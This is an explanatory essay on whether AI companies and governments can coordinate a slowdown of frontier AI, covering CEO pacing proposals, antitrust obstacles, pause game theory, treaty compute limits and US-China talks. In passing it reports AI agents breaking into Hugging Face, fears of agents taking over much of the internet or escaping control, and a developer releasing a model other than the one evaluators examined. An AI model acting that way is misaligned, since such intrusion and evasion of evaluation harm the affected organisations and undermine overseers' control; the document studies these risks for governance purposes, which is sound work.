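| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that countries can verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start | Participants met senior Chinese officials and company executives |

The requests became more detailed over time. In Venice, participants proposed that developers prove to domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. Countries could refuse market access to those that broke global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

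Some participants work outside academia. The signatories in Beijing included the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. An Anthropic researcher signed in Venice, as did the chair of the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI. These people could put some of the proposals into practice themselves, although signing did not bind their organisations.

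The dialogues' access to government is clearest in China. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the four statements, and participants met senior officials at both meetings held there. The list of participants includes no serving US official. The dialogues may therefore give American scientists better access to the Chinese government than to their own.

Evidence of influence is weak. The organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but officials can be enthusiastic about a proposal without adopting it. Better evidence would be a Chinese regulation or negotiating position that used the scientists' wording, or an official citing the dialogues as a reason for a decision. Even that would not show that the meetings were necessary, because Yao and several other Chinese participants were already eminent enough to be heard without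 them.

Rani concluded from the Pugwash case that unofficial talks need trust between participants, access to decision makers and a moment when governments are already interested in a deal. Repeated meetings may have built that trust, but the timing for a deal on AI looks much worse. Brookings describes a widening divide between the United States and China at the AI summits of summer 2026. The US government sent a lower-level adviser to one summit, and the adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth.

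AI scientists also need special meetings less than nuclear scientists did in 1957, since they can read one another's papers and meet at ordinary conferences. The dialogues are probably most useful for producing texts that Chinese and Western scientists can each show to their own officials. So far those texts have not stopped developers from crossing the red lines. The break-in at Hugging Face came more than two years after participants at the Beijing meeting proposed banning AI that enables cyberattacks.

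## Whether AI companies can agree to slow down without governments

The scientists who met in Beijing could only propose limits on AI, but the head of an AI company can order staff to stop a training run without any credential or official approval. Stopping together with competitors is harder, because each company has to believe that the others will stop too, and competition law restricts what rivals may promise each other.

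### The calls of 12 September 2026

Within nine hours, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed in the evening and added that the details still needed work.

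*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thought this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

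He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models could teach them a great deal, so he believed even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he did not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. His plan had three steps:

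1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes agreed checkpoints for the second step. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before continuing. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

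Amodei wanted governments to be involved too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) put more weight on legislation. It proposed that US law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had sounded more open to a pause in June. Felstead reported that the company said then that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause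 if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Critics doubt that the evaluators will be independent. The American Conservative notes that METR, which Amodei gave as an example, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much income at stake may hesitate to report a serious breach. Rival companies would have the same reason as the public to distrust its findings, yet they would be relying on those findings when deciding whether to slow down.

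### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that harm competition, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the Act only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the reasons behind them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

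A coordinated pause resembles a limit on output, because competitors would agree to offer fewer products or offer them later. If a court treated it as one, the companies could not defend themselves by proving that the danger was real.

Felstead, a specialist in competition law, thinks the companies might lose even under the rule of reason. He cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided, by passing the Act, that competition produces better results. Felstead says a court might treat AI more leniently, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and damages of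 three times the loss.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they accept AI needs to slow down for safety but object to the companies arranging it among themselves.

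*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. A court could find that there was no agreement, because the executives endorsed a direction but their posts that day set no speed, date or penalty. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have less reason to ask the government for permission openly.

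### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to cooperation among airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

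Both companies could be right, because they seem to have had different conversations in mind. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Agreeing to delay their next models reduces what companies sell, unlike sharing a method for detecting deception in a model. AI companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

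Antitrust officials have mostly agreed with OpenAI about safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement would help a company warn its rivals about a rogue agent, but it does not settle whether companies may discuss when to release their models.

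A waiver from federal regulators also would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could protect the companies more fully, but the proposal furthest along in September was much narrower than a pause would require. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wanted to let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and data theft by Chinese companies. Lawmakers had reportedly added their proposal to the annual defence bill.

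Opponents of an exemption come from both left and right. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, later a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such a request and accused the companies of "moat digging", or keeping out challengers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

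Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, supports restraining AI companies but objects to letting them decide how. She compares their plans to Meta's attempts at self-governance from about 2018, which she thinks served mainly to hold off regulators. In *Slippery slop*, she argues that laws on defective products and negligence already apply to AI, and that Congress should add mandatory testing and independent oversight.

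Critics also point to Anthropic's financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. A slowdown could protect Anthropic from its rivals, but it would also delay the company's own products. Amodei would have made much the same proposal if he was sincere, so the timing is weak evidence of his motives.

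Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, telling the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily instead, which each could lawfully do on its own. Anthropic had already said in June that a company pausing alone would only change who was in the lead.

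### A two-company example

A simple game shows why a company might keep racing even if it would prefer everyone to stop. Companies A and B each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

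If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused.

A penalty can change this. Suppose inspectors detect racing with probability p, and a company they catch loses F. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and an average of 4 − pF by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and an average of 1 − pF by racing. In both cases pausing is better once pF exceeds 1. The penalty must then be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and above 10 if they catch only a tenth. Better verification allows a smaller penalty, but somebody must still be able to collect it.

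The companies might both pause without a penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each pauses as long as the other does, but threatens to race forever after a breach. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first period, when it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later period, when it gets 1 instead of 3. Let d be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. The later losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today, which is at least as large as the initial gain when d is one third or more. Companies that care even moderately about the future would therefore keep pausing.

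This result assumes that each company sees a breach before the next period begins. If a breach stayed hidden for one extra period, the cheating company would gain twice before the punishment started, and d would have to be at least 0.58. A secret training run that lasted many months would weaken the threat of punishment further.

The threat also works only if the contest continues. A company might weight next year at 0.9 but see only a 30% chance that the race will still be open by then. Its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, which is too low for the threat to work. Many people in AI expect that whichever company builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive lead, and anyone who believes that has little reason to fear punishment later. A newcomer can also take the lead while the original companies keep their promises to each other.

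The result changes again if a company thinks racing would endanger it. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. A would then pause if it expected B to pause, since 3 is better than 2, and race if it expected B to race, since 1 is better than 0. Each company would pause without the threat of a penalty if it had good reason to believe the other would too. Anthropic's offer in June to pause if others verifiably did so fits this second game better than the first.

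### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The best-developed scheme for companies dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers stop only when a test finds something dangerous, instead of all stopping at once as that year's open letter had asked. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
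2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

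Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a capability must be, and how similar two models must be, to require a pause. Whoever settled those questions would largely determine how often companies paused.

They described four versions of the scheme. The table combines their account with Felstead's assessment of the legal risk.

| Version | What holds companies to it | Who decides when work resumes | Government's role | Antitrust risk |
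|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Almost none | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers together | None in running it | High, because it could be illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Encouragement | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
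| Required pausing | Law, enforced with fines | A regulator | Central | Mostly disappears |

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in resembled voluntary pausing. According to Holland & Knight, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model. OpenAI needed nobody's consent to do this and could choose when to resume, and by late September it was releasing new models again. Amodei urged every leading developer to act as though the incident had happened to it, roughly as the scheme's third step requires, but he could not make them do so.

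A pausing agreement would bind companies more firmly. They would sign a contract requiring them to have outsiders test their models, to tell one another about failures, and to pause when any member's model failed. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign. They also pointed out that a company could break the contract, pay the penalty and carry on, so they suggested tying penalties to revenue. In the example, F has to be large compared with what a leading model can earn.

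The features that make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and consequences for cheating all help to prove that an agreement exists. Companies that tried to raise p and F by contract would therefore create evidence that plaintiffs could use against them.

Alaga and Schuett preferred a mutual auditor as a compromise between what would be desirable and what might happen. Each company would deal only with the auditor, which would test every company's models and, if one failed, tell the other companies to stop. They thought separate contracts with a third party would probably avoid the antitrust problem, though they said they were not experts in antitrust law. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

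Companies would need to trust the auditor a great deal, because a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars and a leading company might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its competitors. Amodei's embedded evaluators could become something like this auditor if several companies admitted the same organisation. For now their job is to check and report, which would raise the chance of detecting a breach but add no penalty.

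Companies could also get around the tests. OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one outside evaluators had examined. Even an honest developer might improve its methods on small models during a pause, then make a sudden leap in capabilities when the pause ended. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted a pause to restrict research into new capabilities as well as product releases.

Required pausing deals with more of these problems than the other versions. A regulator could inspect companies, fine them and cover those that would not volunteer. It would also largely remove the antitrust risk, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. But legislation is slow, companies may lobby to weaken it, and a government friendly to industry may not enforce it. Alaga and Schuett thought the law should eventually require pauses. Felstead calls action by Congress the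 cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### Could a few executives simply arrange it?

One counterargument is that the problem is easier than all this suggests. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis each run or help run a leading developer, and all have warned that AI could be extremely dangerous. They are powerful, wealthy and used to organising difficult things. If they met and decided to stop, they could presumably win over the others they needed and hire experts to design the inspections. They could also approach China's leader, who has no obvious reason to want a technology that might destroy his country. On this view, the executives call the race unstoppable because they have not seriously tried to stop it.

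If the four believe their own warnings, they should be playing the second game, in which each company needs only assurance that the others will slow down too. September's events support part of the argument, since the four endorsed the same essay within a day. Altman hinted at private conversations with other AI leaders, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. He also reportedly told his staff that the industry would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead. Reaching the right people was evidently not the main obstacle. But no agreed limit on training has been made public, even in the White House accord.

 

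Executives are also not completely free to slow down. Boards and investors gave Altman, Amodei and Hassabis much of their power and could withdraw their support if the companies fell behind. Musk owns more of his business but still needs capital from investors who expect growth. Townhall estimates that Anthropic lost $10 billion to $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and that OpenAI will lose about $14 billion in 2026. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and Holland & Knight lists duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement.

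Alaga and Schuett thought companies could overcome investors' objections by pausing together, because investors would then have few better places to put their money. This would work only if nearly every strong developer joined. Executives can also resist some financial pressure on their own. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

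Another reply is that the executives may not share the same fear. An executive who thinks his own company can build superintelligence safely, and that a rival cannot, has a reason to build it first. He might even accept a substantial risk from his own system if he thought the rival's would almost certainly escape control. The payoffs would then look more like those of the first game, even though everyone believed that AI was dangerous.

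A pause by four companies would also leave out others, including Meta, whose head did not join the calls on 12 September. Townhall estimates that Meta's models trail the best ones by about four months. If that is right and Meta kept going, it would catch up about four months into the pause. The four companies could not force Meta to join, and punishing it for refusing would add to their antitrust risk. A law could include Meta from the start.

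Competition from China limits a pause in the same way. Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett considered this worry overblown, partly because US export controls made it hard for Chinese companies to get advanced chips. That reason has weakened since the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

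Amodei's plan also gave Chinese developers little reason to cooperate, since he wanted to keep restricting their access to chips while American companies slowed down. Tom's Hardware reported that the state newspaper China Daily compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A pause longer than the American lead would require Chinese companies to stop too, and no contract among the four American developers could force them to.

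## When an international restriction needs national governments

A government can stop a company that wants to continue. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Both companies obeyed, although the Trump administration followed few clear rules in these cases.

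Both are American, so the administration needed nobody else's consent. It could not have given the same order to a developer in China.

### What only states can do

Unlike a contract between developers, a law can bind companies that refuse to agree to it and companies that do not exist yet, and the state can punish those that break it. A state can also inspect a building over the owner's objections and block exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. It can make treaties with other governments to reach developers in their countries.

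Permanent inspection is normal in some industries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

### When companies could manage alone

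A private pause is easiest when two developers are in the same country, both want to slow down, each can see what the other is training, and the pause lasts three months. If competition law allowed it, each might need only an assurance that the other would stop too. Changing these conditions one at a time shows when governments become necessary.

Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is about 90% with two developers and 60% with ten. A larger group therefore needs penalties or close monitoring even if every member is fairly reliable.

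**Willingness.** One capable developer that refuses to join, as Meta might, can undo the pause. The others need a government to stop the one that refuses, even if every developer is in the same country.

If one of the two developers is Chinese, no single government can bind both. Even if both companies were willing, they would probably need permission, since either government could forbid its company from admitting foreign evaluators or giving up a national advantage. The restriction would then need an agreement between the two governments.

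**Verification.** Seismic instruments can detect a large underground nuclear test from far away, but a data centre training a new model can look much like one running an old model. Outside evaluators can tell the difference if a company lets them in, but finding a second data centre that the company has hidden takes search powers or an intelligence agency.

A long pause has to cover more developers in more countries than a short one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 after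 five years, and many more organisations could afford to build it.

Companies could plausibly manage a pause of a few months among a few willing developers in one country. A restriction lasting years needs governments, because it will eventually have to cover developers who are unwilling, foreign or hidden.

### An agreement to ban the largest training runs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote one of the most detailed plans for such a restriction, a draft treaty with commentary on each article. Under Article I, every member would prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and would help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere.

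Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The agreement therefore limits the number of computing operations used in training, which inspectors can estimate. Article IV sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
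| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban's computing threshold would be one hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, a US AI safety bill. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations and was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because they expected better methods to make models of any given size more dangerous.

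Article III gives most of the power to the United States and China, the only initial members of its executive council. The council would have to agree on every new policy, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

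A company planning a training run between the two main limits would have to show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing on site, and either side could refuse. A university in France would need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments to train a medium-sized model, unless it worked in an exempted field such as medical technology.

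Article V would require each country, within 120 days, to place every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit but would need years to exceed the upper one.

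That protection would not last if training methods kept improving. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, two years of progress would cut the operations needed for a given capability to a ninth, so 16 chips could do in 81 days what used to take them two years. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing power would fail without this restriction, though they accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

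Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but non-members would normally get none. Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor how data centres used their chips, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared computations. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

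Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a project by other means, and chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable. These measures might deter a small country, but they are much less likely to deter the United States or China, since neither could attack the other's data centres without risking a war between nuclear powers. The agreement would hold between those two only while each feared superintelligence more than it wanted to be the first to build it.

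Hidden data centres are another weakness. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At the same efficiency as the small cluster, 1,000 chips would reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. They would need more than three years to reach 10^26, so the agreement would be better at preventing a secret project on the scale of today's largest models than at enforcing its own limit.

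### A treaty that lets development continue

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposed a less restrictive treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold of computing power if they passed audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. An international network of government institutes like Britain's AI Security Institute would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

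Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals for such a threshold differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 operations in a treaty co-written by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, to 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals have several tiers. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 operations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25.

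A conditional treaty depends on tests of AI models much more than a ban does, and those tests are not yet good enough to support one. The British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They cannot easily prove that a system is dangerous either, because a model that answers hard questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. One researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggests a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with a model's help. This trial would be more likely to convince a minister.

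The treaty's effect would depend on whether regulators had to prove danger or developers had to prove safety. If regulators had to show that a model was dangerous, most development would continue, because they could rarely do so. Miotti and his co-author want developers to show that their models are safe. If nobody knows how to do that for the most advanced systems, a conditional treaty with this rule would work as a ban.

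The two plans also need different members. Scher and colleagues' agreement cannot begin without the United States and China. The conditional treaty would build on existing institutes, which Scholefield and colleagues listed in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. That group of friendly governments could start sooner, but it leaves out China. The institutes would also need new powers, since the American institute evaluates models under voluntary agreements.

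### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei, whose three-step plan ends with global coordination, has discussed several levels of international agreement. Each higher level requires governments to give up more.

| Agreement | What governments would have to do | Amodei's position |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Admit serious failures to a rival | Welcomed the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up |
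| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Obey it in their own laboratories and make developers block such uses | Hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to one in September 2026 |
| Speed limit on AI progress | Agree how to measure progress, inspect training and hold back military AI | Wants one in the longer term but expects it to be very difficult |
| Full pause | Account for the world's large chip clusters and stop new training everywhere | Calls it infeasible and undesirable |

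In September, Amodei said that military incentives were the main obstacle to a speed limit. In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be made safe. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes these remarks, calls it national suicide to trust China even with a ban on biological weapons. It argues that other countries can detect a nuclear test, but nobody outside can see AI development because it takes place behind firewalls.

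This is a serious objection to a speed limit, because a country that secretly exceeded one could gain a lot. It is weaker against the ban on biological weapons, because neither government gains if a chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen. Each therefore has its own reason to make its companies prevent that. A secret state weapons programme would still be hard to detect.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

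The United States has to take part in any serious restriction because most of the leading developers are American, and China has to because its developers could overtake the American ones during a long pause. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, explains why neither country had agreed to binding limits. The US government can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees no reason to accept international constraints on them. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Yet Scher and colleagues' agreement would require that kind of access for medium-sized training runs.

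The U.S. and Chinese governments have moved closer since September, though only in talks. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had held their first AI dialogue even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round by November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

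On 26 September Trump ruled out anything more ambitious, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not integrate its AI work with China's. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what Scher and colleagues had estimated in 2025. If he is right, the United States could slow down for several months without being overtaken, which weakens his case against any slowdown. He would presumably answer that he wants to keep the whole lead.

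Xi sounded more cautious. He said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. But he did not offer to slow Chinese development, and state media attacked the American proposals for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

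By November the agenda had grown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

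The next day Trump went further, telling reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what these would be or when they would apply. He had just told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to international bodies and not to a deal between two leaders. He is expected to meet Xi again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

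It is unclear how far the talks should go. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the September session to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. Brookings warned against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation over limits on AI models. IFP, another US think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification methods. This would keep a stronger agreement possible without requiring either side to accept one now. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so an incident channel could be an early step towards their much stricter plan.

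The dispute over chip sales to China could block progress. Washington announced new curbs on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump now says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. By contrast, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would normally let China buy chips as a reward for joining. Amodei's plan would keep the export controls, which would rule out that reward.

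### What other governments can do

Middle powers are countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China. Many have become less interested in strict rules. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain has concentrated on attracting American investment, that the EU has moved away from safety and towards competitiveness, and that many poorer countries put access to AI first.

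The Netherlands and Taiwan have unusual power over the supply of chips because the Netherlands could restrict exports of ASML's machines and Taiwan could restrict exports of TSMC's chips. Such restrictions could slow the growth of computing power everywhere, but would not affect the chips companies already own. Taiwan is also unlikely to defy the United States, whose support it needs for its defence. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining the agreement they propose, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

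Other middle powers can regulate what happens on their own territory and what companies sell there. The British bill to ban superintelligence would stop a company from building it in Britain, but the same company could continue in California. Middle powers can also prepare for a wider agreement. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on technical verification methods, which they could do before the United States and China agree on anything.

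US states have more direct power over the leading companies, many of which are based in California. State laws already require some developers to publish their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company supported these laws but that transparency is no longer enough. It also argues that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals. A state could go further and require a pause, but developers could move their training elsewhere, and Congress could overrule the state. The Constitution also forbids states from making treaties, so California could not agree to matching restrictions with China.

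### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may make rapid progress only after a disaster makes inaction intolerable. They point to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks. They argue that governments should prepare for such a crisis by drafting agreements, deciding which AI risks are unacceptable and giving safety institutes the power to act in an emergency.

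Examples of this kind show that a crisis can produce rules, but not how often it does. Wilkinson and colleagues include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis may not produce them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, four months after their paper came out, is a partial test. Since then the United States has gained a task force, a voluntary accord with AI companies and an incident channel with China, but no binding limit on development. However, the break-in did little economic damage, so it may have been too small to lead to one.

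A bigger crisis could also come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards they would have to control who runs the model as well as who trains new ones, which would require much more intrusive measures. If the crisis were a permanent loss of control over AI, governments would have no chance to write better rules.

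Preparation is therefore useful even to someone who doubts that a crisis will help. Preparation could also give outside experts unusual influence. Officials with only days to respond will probably start from an existing text, and its drafters may have settled details that nobody has time to reconsider.

### The case against restriction

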